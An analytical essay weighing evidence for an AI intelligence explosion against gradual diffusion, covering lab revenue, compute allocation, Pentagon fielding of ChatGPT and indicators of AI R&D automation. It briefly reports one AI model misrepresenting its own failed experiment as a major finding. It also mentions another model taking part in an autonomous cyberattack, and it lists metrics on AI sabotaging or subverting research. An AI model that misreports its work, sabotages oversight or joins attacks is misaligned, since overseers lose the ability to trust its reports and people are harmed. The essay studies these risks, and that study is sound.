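None of these surveys measures how much anyone depends on AI. A firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit in McKinsey's survey was flat, which could mean that most companies are still in the dip of the J-curve. But the share would also stay flat if the companies already reporting an effect went from a 1% gain in profit to a 10% gain. McKinsey's share is higher than the Census Bureau's share of firms that use AI at all, so the two surveys must cover very different companies.

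### Revenue that grows quickly

Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives figures from the company's S-1 filing, and Fortune covered the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Three of the entries below are calculated from the published totals and growth rates, so they are approximate.

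| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | – |
| Second, 2025 | $0.8 billion | 110% |
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | 77% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 45% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 130% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

Growth was just as slow in late 2025, immediately before the two fastest quarters in the table, so the latest slowdown need not be the start of a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the third-quarter slowdown to unpopular models, data-retention problems with Fable, and an impressive rival, Astra, and he expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, the slowdown mostly reflects competition between laboratories and is weak evidence of how quickly the economy can absorb AI.

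You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as, or faster than, any previous company of their size. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Both companies' revenues are still small relative to the whole economy, with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, equal to about 0.2% of US output.

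Total revenue growth can also accelerate without any company growing faster than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it rises. If one company starts with 90% of the market and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

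Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Revenue is good evidence that customers find the products useful, but falling prices can hide growth in use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. If the price of a task falls to a tenth and people do it ten times as often, revenue doesn't change.

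Fast revenue growth is consistent with either trajectory. An explosion would produce better models, which would sell better. But much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code and its office counterpart, Claude Cowork. Programmers already keep their work in files that an AI can edit and test, so they had less to reorganise than most people. Diffusion theorists would expect the earliest sales in this kind of work. Revenue also pays for more computing power, which a company can use for ordinary products or for automating its research.

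### Is capability really so far ahead?

Saying that revenue and adoption lag capability assumes that AI could already do the work and that firms have been slow to use it, but benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

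At 65%, a person would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearer.

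Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

Few organisations understand AI better than Epoch or are more willing to use it, so slow habits can't explain much of the gap there. The models were not yet good enough. That weakens the argument that capability is already far ahead and only institutions hold it back. It doesn't favour an explosion or diffusion, because people who expect an explosion can expect the next models to pass, while people who expect diffusion can point out that reliability takes years. The test also covers only released models.

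Useful work often has to meet every requirement, so the value of a model's work can stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. If a job has 20 requirements and the model meets each with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability p^20.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

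The same pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, a test built from weeks of messy office files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects AI completes well enough for a paying client, has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. A moderate improvement in reliability could produce a sixfold rise like this, so a surge in sales would be weak evidence that AI progress itself had accelerated.

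High scores on benchmarks of economically valuable work would still leave part of the lag in revenue and adoption unexplained. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and found the tasks too well defined and self-contained to represent a whole profession.

### How much a lag should change an estimate

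Suppose that over the next year benchmarks keep rising while adoption and productivity continue to trail behind. Someone who expects diffusion might have given this a 95% chance. Under an explosion, the probability depends on whether the gains reach customers within the year. If there is a 70% chance that they stay mostly inside the laboratories, where a lag is again 95% likely, and a 30% chance that they spread quickly, where it is 40% likely, the total is

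$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4 \approx 0.79$$

The table applies these invented figures to someone who starts with a 25% probability of an explosion.

| | The lag continues | The lag closes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under explosion | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Probability under diffusion | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| Probability of explosion afterwards | 22% | 58% |

Another year of slow adoption should barely change the estimated probability of an explosion. To cut it from 25% to 10%, the lag would have to be only a third as likely under an explosion as under diffusion, which means no more than about 32% likely. That requires believing that an explosion would have about a two-in-three chance of showing up clearly in economic data within a year.

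There is little reason to think that a lag in revenue and adoption points to diffusion. In *AI 2027*, only nine months separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence, less time than many firms would need to redesign their work. The J-curve makes an early economic signal even less likely, since measured productivity could fall while firms prepare to use the new systems. Both camps also expect the economy to look much as it does today until strong AGI.

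If the lag closed, that would be more informative, but less so than the table suggests, because rapid diffusion of models that improve at the familiar pace could also close it. If the lag has a 15% chance of closing under the diffusion account, instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.4 and the estimate rises only to 32%.

### Who gets the chips

How a laboratory divides its computing power between research and paying customers bears more directly on the question than revenue or adoption does, because an intelligence explosion needs computing power for research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, so research took about 60% of the total. The first figure is the company's reported spending on training. For the second, Epoch AI started from a reported gross margin of 40% and treated the other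 60% of revenue as the cost of running models for customers.

This estimate is too high for the second quarter of 2026. At 60 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, serving that quarter's customers would have cost about $7 billion. But *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter was $5.6 billion. Serving customers must therefore have cost less than 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and how much less depends on how much of the computing went to research.

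A fall in research's share of compute would not show that research was slowing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If total compute quadruples while research's share falls from 60% to 45%, research still gets three times as much compute. We can't infer much from a high share either, since Anthropic already spent more on research than on serving customers in 2025, when AI did far less of that research.

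Accounts of computing use that separate only training from running models would miss the most important part, the work of automated researchers, because these are running models and their work could be counted with answers to customers. A more useful record would have separate entries for customers, training runs, experiments and the laboratory's own agents. If the agents' share grew from a few per cent to a third of all computing, the company would be committing heavily to automating AI research. Anthropic's proposal to report regularly on how it divides its computing power could supply this record, if the categories are fine enough.

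### Turning customers away

A growing research share is stronger evidence when the company gives up sales for it. Chips are scarce enough that companies can face a choice between research and sales. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet full demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Such a shortage also makes the adoption figures harder to interpret, because some of the lag may come from unmet demand.

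Anthropic spends an average of less than 48 cents on computing to earn a dollar, so at that rate, moving $1 billion of computing from customers to research would reduce its sales by more than $2 billion. Its growth in the first half of 2026 doesn't look like that of a company making this trade. The third quarter is less clear, because revenue grew by 47% while computing costs grew by nearly 80%, from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to almost 59 cents. Diverting chips to research would produce this pattern, but so would paying high prices for extra capacity, and Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for its operating loss that quarter.

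Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic might accept a large loss of sales if it thought recursive self-improvement was close. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to pressure to keep sales up, since the company has promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing and its margins will suffer if demand slows.

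Its savings would let it ignore that pressure for a while. Parekh reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If its computing bill started at $40 billion a year and grew fourfold annually, that money would cover the bill for about 15 months without any revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. That is longer than the nine months in *AI 2027*. The need for revenue makes a laboratory unlikely to go years without serving customers, but it would not prevent a short, very deliberate push.

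The clearest evidence of an explosion would be a company tightening usage limits or turning away new customers while giving its own agents a growing share of its chips. Suppose this has a 40% chance of happening under an explosion and a 10% chance under diffusion, since a company might also do it to keep up with a rival. Seeing it would then raise a 25% estimate of the probability of an explosion to 57%. Usage limits alone would be much weaker evidence, because a chip shortage could also cause them.

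### Models that need less adaptation

The comparison with electricity depends on customers having to reorganise. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might learn a firm's existing procedures, work within them, and help the firm reorganise later. If each new generation of AI needed less work from the customer, the main reason to expect a long delay would weaken.

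Researchers could measure how much adaptation matters by giving a new model to two similar groups of firms. The first group uses it with their existing procedures, and the second gets several months of help with software, training and redesign. If the second group gains 30% and the first gains 5%, adaptation still matters a great deal. If the next model brings gains of 32% with help and 25% without, adaptation matters much less. The researchers would also need to record how much of the adaptation the AI company did, since a vendor that builds a connection to every common accounting program is doing work that firms would otherwise have to do themselves.

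Epoch AI's test offers a small version of this measure. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They expect much more economic impact as AI reaches the same standard on other tasks. The average score will understate this progress if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master. For example, five tasks at 65% and a sixth at 100% average 71%, but removing the sixth lowers the average to 65%. The number of tasks that Epoch hands over to AI, and the hours its staff spend preparing and correcting the work, would be better signs than the average.

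Firms' plans provide a rougher check for the whole economy. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In 2023, firms' expectations implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were much more accurate, with just over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it two quarters later. If models suddenly needed less adaptation, adoption should exceed these plans.

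The latest data hint slightly at this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the share reported in December 2026 was a quarter. A gap of about two points could easily be noise or reflect cheaper products, and starting to use AI is much easier than reorganising around it. If adoption ran ten points ahead of plan, and firms also reported spending less on training and redesign, the electricity comparison would be much harder to defend. Even then, we would need a separate measure of the pace of research to tell whether an explosion had produced the better models.

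## What do government fielding times reveal?

Governments tend to adopt AI more slowly than firms because a tool has to meet more requirements before officials can rely on it. Fielding time, the wait between a capability becoming available and its routine use in government, depends much more on the institution than on the AI labs, so a long fielding time is about as likely before an explosion as under gradual diffusion. Fielding time also determines how far a government's tools would lag behind the leading models if progress sped up.

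### Twelve years to field a weapon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years to reach *initial operational capability*, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

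The detailed figures give a slightly lower average of about 137 months, or 11.4 years. The 43 programmes that have reached this point took 132 months on average, and another 17 that have not are projected to take 149, so the 12-year figure fits the unfinished programmes better than the whole group. That figure also leaves out six programmes that have yet to set new dates, mostly because of long delays, and GAO expects the average to rise.

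GAO attributes much of the delay to the Pentagon fixing requirements before design begins, so a weapon can be obsolete by the time it arrives. Immature technology, faulty software and poor test results add to the delay. The Pentagon has a faster route that is meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. In a separate report in June, GAO noted that the Army's augmented-reality headset had no operational capability after three attempts over eight years.

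The average fielding time for weapons could not show an intelligence explosion in time to be useful, because most weapons that reach units before 2030 belong to programmes that began long before today's AI models existed. Even if AI halved the length of every programme starting now, the average would barely change for years.

### The steps to routine use

A government can field software much sooner than a ship or an aircraft, but the steps are similar. The examples below come from GenAI.mil, the AI platform that the Pentagon opened to its staff in December 2025. Most appear in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) and Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

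| Step | What has to happen | A cause of delay at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Officials decide what the tool is for and who may use it | Before the launch, staff didn't know what the rules allowed |
| Funding | Congress approves the money | Nearly $30 billion for AI computing is in a request for the 2027 budget |
| Procurement | The government and the supplier agree on terms | A dispute over permitted uses kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform |
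| Security authorisation | Specialists test the system and approve it for certain data | Two agencies check each model's environment |
| Integration | Engineers connect the tool to computing power, data and user accounts | Each user's security conditions differ |
| Training and doctrine | People learn the tool, and the organisation changes how it works | 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, and there was a waiting list |

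Claude was absent from GenAI.mil for reasons unrelated to its ability, which shows that a single step in the process can keep a model from being fielded. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026.

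The last step usually takes longest because people have to change how they work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth recognised this in the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that an "AI-first" force would have to redesign its procedures and tactics as if today's AI had existed when it first drew them up. The factory owners David described faced much the same task with electric motors.

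### ChatGPT's route to the Pentagon

Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

ChatGPT was an early test of government fielding times. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it planned to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The table measures fielding time from the release of GPT-5.4, which was covered on release day in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026).

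| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since GPT-5.4's release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 | 0 |
| Early June | Federal agencies can use GPT-5.4 through Amazon's cloud | About 90 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | 126 |
| 4 August | GPT-5.6 is available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise | 152 |
| 31 August | ChatGPT opens on GenAI.mil | 179 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 182 |

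The Department of War's official launch notice doesn't mention a model version, but a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff were getting version 5.4 and would "soon" get GPT-5.6. If so, the Pentagon took about six times its target time to field version 5.4. It had also missed the target for GPT-5.6, which had been public for 53 days by then, based on the date in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

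Most of the delay came from building a secure place to run the model. Staff may not put the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified documents into a commercial chatbot, so engineers had to build a separate environment. A former defence official told Nextgov/FCW that DISA builds this environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The schedule slipped late in this process. In June, an OpenAI manager still expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026).

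The 4 August entry shows how quickly a model can be fielded when an approved environment already exists. ChatGPT Enterprise had clearance under FedRAMP, the government's common security programme for cloud services. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was available through ChatGPT Enterprise, 26 days after the model's broad release. The comparison isn't exact, because the Pentagon's security rules are stricter, but it suggests that later models could reach GenAI.mil much faster than the first one did. The time GPT-5.6 took to replace GPT-5.4 on GenAI.mil would be a fairer test of the 30-day target than the launch.

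### Access and reliance

These dates all mark when staff could first use a model. It is harder to find out whether they rely on it, and the published user counts measure different things. The first and third figures below come from a speech by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, which DefenseScoop covered. The second comes from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the fourth from a June notice by the department. The last two come from *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

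| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Users of AI in the department |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil in its first two months |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day", according to Michael |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil so far |
| 31 August | 1.7 million | Users, with no period given |
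| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

Michael's claim of daily use is hard to reconcile with the "tens of millions" of prompts listed in the official notice for the first six months. If that means 20 to 90 million, the 1.6 million users wrote an average of 12 to 56 prompts each, or at most about two a week. Some people joined late, which raises the weekly rate a little, but the typical user probably wrote prompts much less often than daily.

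Orders from leadership also drove much of the growth. In December, Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a pop-up announced the launch so abruptly that some staff suspected a cyberattack. In September's weekly figure, someone who tried one prompt to satisfy a manager could count the same as someone who used the platform all week.

Michael's examples are drafting job descriptions and a report to Congress, which he said took five hours of staff time instead of 200. That is a real saving, but a person can read the draft before it is used. Other government uses need much more than access to a chatbot.

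Military commanders need to know how a system fails during an operation and who answers for its mistakes. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The military has other AI tools for that, and reportedly used them extensively against Iran. Michael said people still draw up the target lists, but AI could help choose when to strike by weighing the weather and the position of friendly forces. Helping to time strikes is much more consequential than drafting, but it wouldn't increase GenAI.mil's user count.

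Intelligence work often needs a model on a classified network, cut off from the commercial cloud. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is cleared only for unclassified material. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks. An agreement completes only part of procurement, and analysts may still take a long time to trust the system's output.

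Using AI to decide someone's benefits also raises legal questions. Under April 2025 rules from the White House budget office, AI is "high-impact" if it is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects a person's access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and give people a way to appeal. Following these rules could keep a good model out of routine use for months, while an agency that ignored them could field a bad one in a week.

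Civilian agencies list their uses of AI in public inventories, but the Defense Department doesn't publish one. GAO reported in July 2025 that the number of uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. One entry can be a small pilot or a system that handles millions of cases, so a doubling of entries doesn't mean that agencies depend on AI twice as much. Anyone could calculate fielding times from the inventories if agencies consistently recorded when each project started and when it entered routine use.

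### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center adopted AI much more easily. It has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* 14 months later, in August 2026. The centre ranks the model among its best tools, and the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

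Several of the usual delays hardly apply to hurricane forecasting. Forecasters already compare many models before they write the official forecast, so they can add a new one without abandoning the others. The weather data is mostly public. Forecasters can also check every model against each storm within days, whereas the Pentagon may not learn for years whether a planning tool gives good advice in war.

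Even so, the centre seems to have adopted the tool faster than it came to rely on it. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the centre's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30% better five days ahead. If forecasters had simply copied the model, the two would have been equally accurate.

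The forecasters may have been right not to copy the model, because nobody knows at the start of a season which model will do best, and a few storms can make any of them look better than it is. But the gap in accuracy between an agency's official output and its best tool's output is a better measure of reliance than a count of logins. If the gap shrank over several seasons because the official forecasts improved, that would show that forecasters were giving the model more weight.

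DeepMind's model is specialised, and the centre could adopt it quickly because the centre's work already suited a new source of predictions. Neither fact bears on whether AI can automate AI research, so fast fielding is no better evidence for an explosion than slow fielding is for diffusion.

### When a delay is informative

GenAI.mil's early growth is a similar case. The number of AI users at the Pentagon rose about 19-fold between December and June. Michael said this was because staff had been using AI at home and knew what it could do, but had lacked permission and a tool to use it at work. A policy change produced most of the increase, and could have done so with an older model.

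War can also speed up approvals. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks and remove obstacles "as if we were at war", so quick approvals in 2026 may reflect a greater tolerance for risk. A government might also hurry because its officials had seen an extraordinary model before the public did, but outsiders could treat that haste as evidence of an explosion only if they could rule out the other reasons for it. This is difficult when a board can waive most rules every month, since waivers would be common during either an explosion or gradual diffusion.

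Fielding time becomes informative when one compares it with the pace of new models. OpenAI released three successors to GPT-5.4 by 3 September, or about one every 61 days:

$$\text{releases behind} \approx \frac{\text{fielding time}}{\text{time between releases}} = \frac{179}{61} \approx 3$$

Three days after ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil, its users were three releases behind the public. That would be true whether those releases were early steps in an intelligence explosion or ordinary product updates. The number of releases they lag by isn't enough to distinguish the two, because it rises both when laboratories release models faster and when officials take longer to field them.

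Companies can also split one advance into several releases, so a capability index measures the gap more consistently. At the recent pace of Anthropic's models, 28.8 points a year, a delay of 179 days leaves a department about 14 points behind. Meeting the 30-day target would cut this to about 2. But if progress were ten times faster than the old pace of 15.5 points a year, a department that always met the target would still be about 13 points behind, almost as far as the 179-day delay leaves it at the recent pace. Its gap to the laboratories' unreleased models would be larger still.

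When planning, a government can assume that its own systems will lag on either trajectory, so it needs to find out which tasks can tolerate the lag. A model three releases old may be good at summarising contracts but hopeless at defending a network against attackers who have the newest one.

### Why it still matters

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a reason to watch fielding times even if they provide no evidence about laboratories. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that military advantage depends on a state's capacity to adopt an innovation as well as on who invents it. His *adoption-capacity theory* distinguishes the financial demands of adoption (how much the innovation costs and whether a state can share that cost with civilian industry) from the organisational demands (how much an armed force has to change to use it well). Britain pioneered the aircraft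 carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies used it more effectively by developing new ways of fighting with it.

Ding's theory is about how widely a technology spreads through an economy, while Horowitz looks at armed forces, where a few commanders can block a change that everyone else has accepted.

On his account, adopting commercial AI models takes little money but a lot of organisational change. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, are worth up to $200 million each, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the $2.4 trillion in GAO's weapons review. Many states could afford that, so those that gained most would be the ones that could retrain people, open up their data and drop old procedures. Cost matters more for classified work, which needs the special data centres for which the Pentagon has requested $30 billion.

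Horowitz's theory would apply less strongly if AI systems could do the adapting themselves, for instance by learning a headquarters' procedures and connecting its databases. However capable the systems became, armed forces would still have to decide how much authority to give them, which is one of the slowest parts of doctrine.

Lizka Vaintrob is more concerned with whether governments could cope with an explosion. In *The AI adoption gap* (2025), written for Forethought, she argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. As the gap grows, officials become less able to respond to dangers from AI or to oversee the companies building it. They may then try to catch up during a crisis, when they have the least time to check what they are installing.

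Vaintrob doesn't conclude that governments should adopt everything as fast as possible, because hasty adoption could put unsafe systems into important roles or give whoever controls those systems influence over the state. Hegseth, by contrast, wrote in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That summer's events support Vaintrob's caution. Kelley notes that GPT-5.6 went live for government work only weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models took part in an autonomous cyberattack. A 26-day fielding time is impressive only if the checks could have caught such a problem.

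Vaintrob therefore favours measures that make adoption faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, modernising data systems and simplifying procurement. She also wants people outside government to build capacity that it could draw on in an emergency. ChatGPT's two routes into government suggest that an agency can start by building and testing a secure environment before it knows which model it will need. It can then spend the weeks after a release testing the model itself.

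## Which signs can be tracked from outside the laboratories?

Outsiders can easily track most of the signs that depend on customers and governments. For example, published dates show how long the Pentagon took to field ChatGPT. Only a few companies can see most of the signs closest to the disputed feedback loop. Nobody outside OpenAI, for instance, can work out how much of the research behind its next model was done by AI agents.

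### Who can see what

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Scores and prices of released models, job postings, securities filings, data-centre construction | Unreleased models, or how a company divides its chips |
| Invited auditors | Scores of unreleased models, training records, dates of internal release, interviews with staff | Anything the company declines to share |
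| Regulators | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | Most figures on research automation |
| Company staff | Experiments, forecasts, decisions about what to build | The same things at rival companies |

Job postings can be misleading. A laboratory might stop advertising for junior engineers because it no longer needed them, but a laboratory close to an explosion might also be hiring as fast as it could. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that people can become more valuable before full automation, because the tasks left to them limit how fast the rest of the work can go.

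Data-centre construction is hard to hide and gives early notice of how much computing power a company will have. But an outside observer cannot tell from the building whether its chips serve customers or run automated researchers.

Auditors can see much more, both at Anthropic and at other companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public data on the pace of progress. But auditors need an invitation, and a company that hasn't publicly promised to keep inviting them could stop without breaking a commitment to the public.

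Information known only to staff can still reach the public if an employee discloses it. Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who reported an alarming but lawful acceleration might not be protected. They suggest rules written for AI companies' staff, like those in California's SB 53.

### CSET's indicators

The CSET workshop produced a table of 14 indicators. Toner and colleagues mark some as especially feasible to collect now and some as especially valuable, which sorts the indicators into four groups.

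| | Especially feasible | Not marked as feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Especially valuable** | Length of task AI can complete; pace of AI research progress; researchers' own impressions | Skill at "messy" tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of the tasks people delegate |
| **Not marked as valuable** | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for running experiments; gap between internal and released models | Benchmarks for ideas; benchmarks for strategy; division of research spending; hiring patterns; new kinds of work for people |

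A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of context or has no clear measure of success. Existing tests contain few of them because clean tasks are easier to write and grade.

The length of task AI can complete is the only one of the three indicators in the top-left cell that outsiders can collect by themselves. Both camps expect it to keep growing, so the pace of research progress would be more informative. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring that pace by how much less computing power a company needs to reach a fixed training loss, but only the company has the data.

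Benchmarks for ideas and strategy are a surprising entry in the bottom-right cell, since evidence that AI can direct research would be among the strongest available. When the workshop met in July 2025, Toner and colleagues knew of no such benchmarks and expected realistic ones to be expensive. That partly changed in 2026, when Jaffe and Sherburn published a test of experimental taste and Kirgis and colleagues published a study of open-ended research. Both teams tested models they did not own.

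Because the best evidence arrives last, Toner and colleagues also suggest a way to anticipate it. They order AI research tasks from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and propose timing how long AI takes to move from one level to the next. If AI took two years to get from engineering to experiments and one more to reach ideas, strategy might not be far off. Someone would still have to judge when AI had reached each level, and the studies of AI's research ability in 2026 show how much people can disagree about that.

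### Fourteen metrics

Chan and Padarath's list also has 14 entries, but it is closer to a set of instructions. For each metric, they describe what to record, how hard the data would be to collect and how reluctant a company might be to share it.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | Comparison of AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
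| Experiments | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
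| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Incidents in which AI subverted research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
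| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Four of these metrics concern only human oversight: sabotage tests, misalignment tests, defects and subversion incidents. They matter for safety in either case but would not help much to distinguish an intelligence explosion from gradual diffusion.

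Of the other ten signs, companies would least mind sharing benchmark scores and staff surveys. These are weaker evidence, because both camps expect scores to rise and staff have badly misjudged their own productivity before. Companies would most want to hide AI's part in big decisions and how they divide their computing power, which are much closer to the feedback loop. If companies choose what to publish, the public will probably see mostly the weaker evidence.

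### The capital share of research spending

The capital share is one of the easiest metrics to collect, because companies already keep the accounts it needs. Chan and colleagues define it as

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs of research}}{\text{all research costs, including salaries}} \times 100\%$$

As AI takes over work from people, companies will probably spend more of their budgets on chips and less on salaries, but this shift is hard to interpret.

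| | Computing | Salaries and other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4 billion | $1 billion | 80% |
| Larger training runs and twice the staff budget | $16 billion | $2 billion | 89% |
| AI replaces half the staff | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | 89% |
| Chip prices halve and nothing else changes | $2 billion | $1 billion | 67% |

Ordinary growth and mass replacement of researchers produce the same result in the second and third rows, while cheaper chips make research look less automated. The percentage also changes little once it is high. Doubling computing spending relative to other costs raises it only from 89% to 94%, so a company would do better to report the ratio of computing spending to other costs.

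Chan and colleagues suggest interpreting the capital share alongside how the company divides its computing power. If the extra money in the second row paid for training runs, the company has simply grown, but if it paid for agents that do research, the higher share is a sign of automation.

Outsiders may soon be able to estimate the capital share from published accounts. The US accounting standard ASU 2024-03 requires listed companies to show how much of each main expense line is employee pay, for financial years that start after 15 December 2026. Research spending minus pay would give an upper limit on computing costs. The estimate would be rough because pay includes share awards, which can change with the stock market even if the research stays the same.

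### Computing, time, efficiency and permissions

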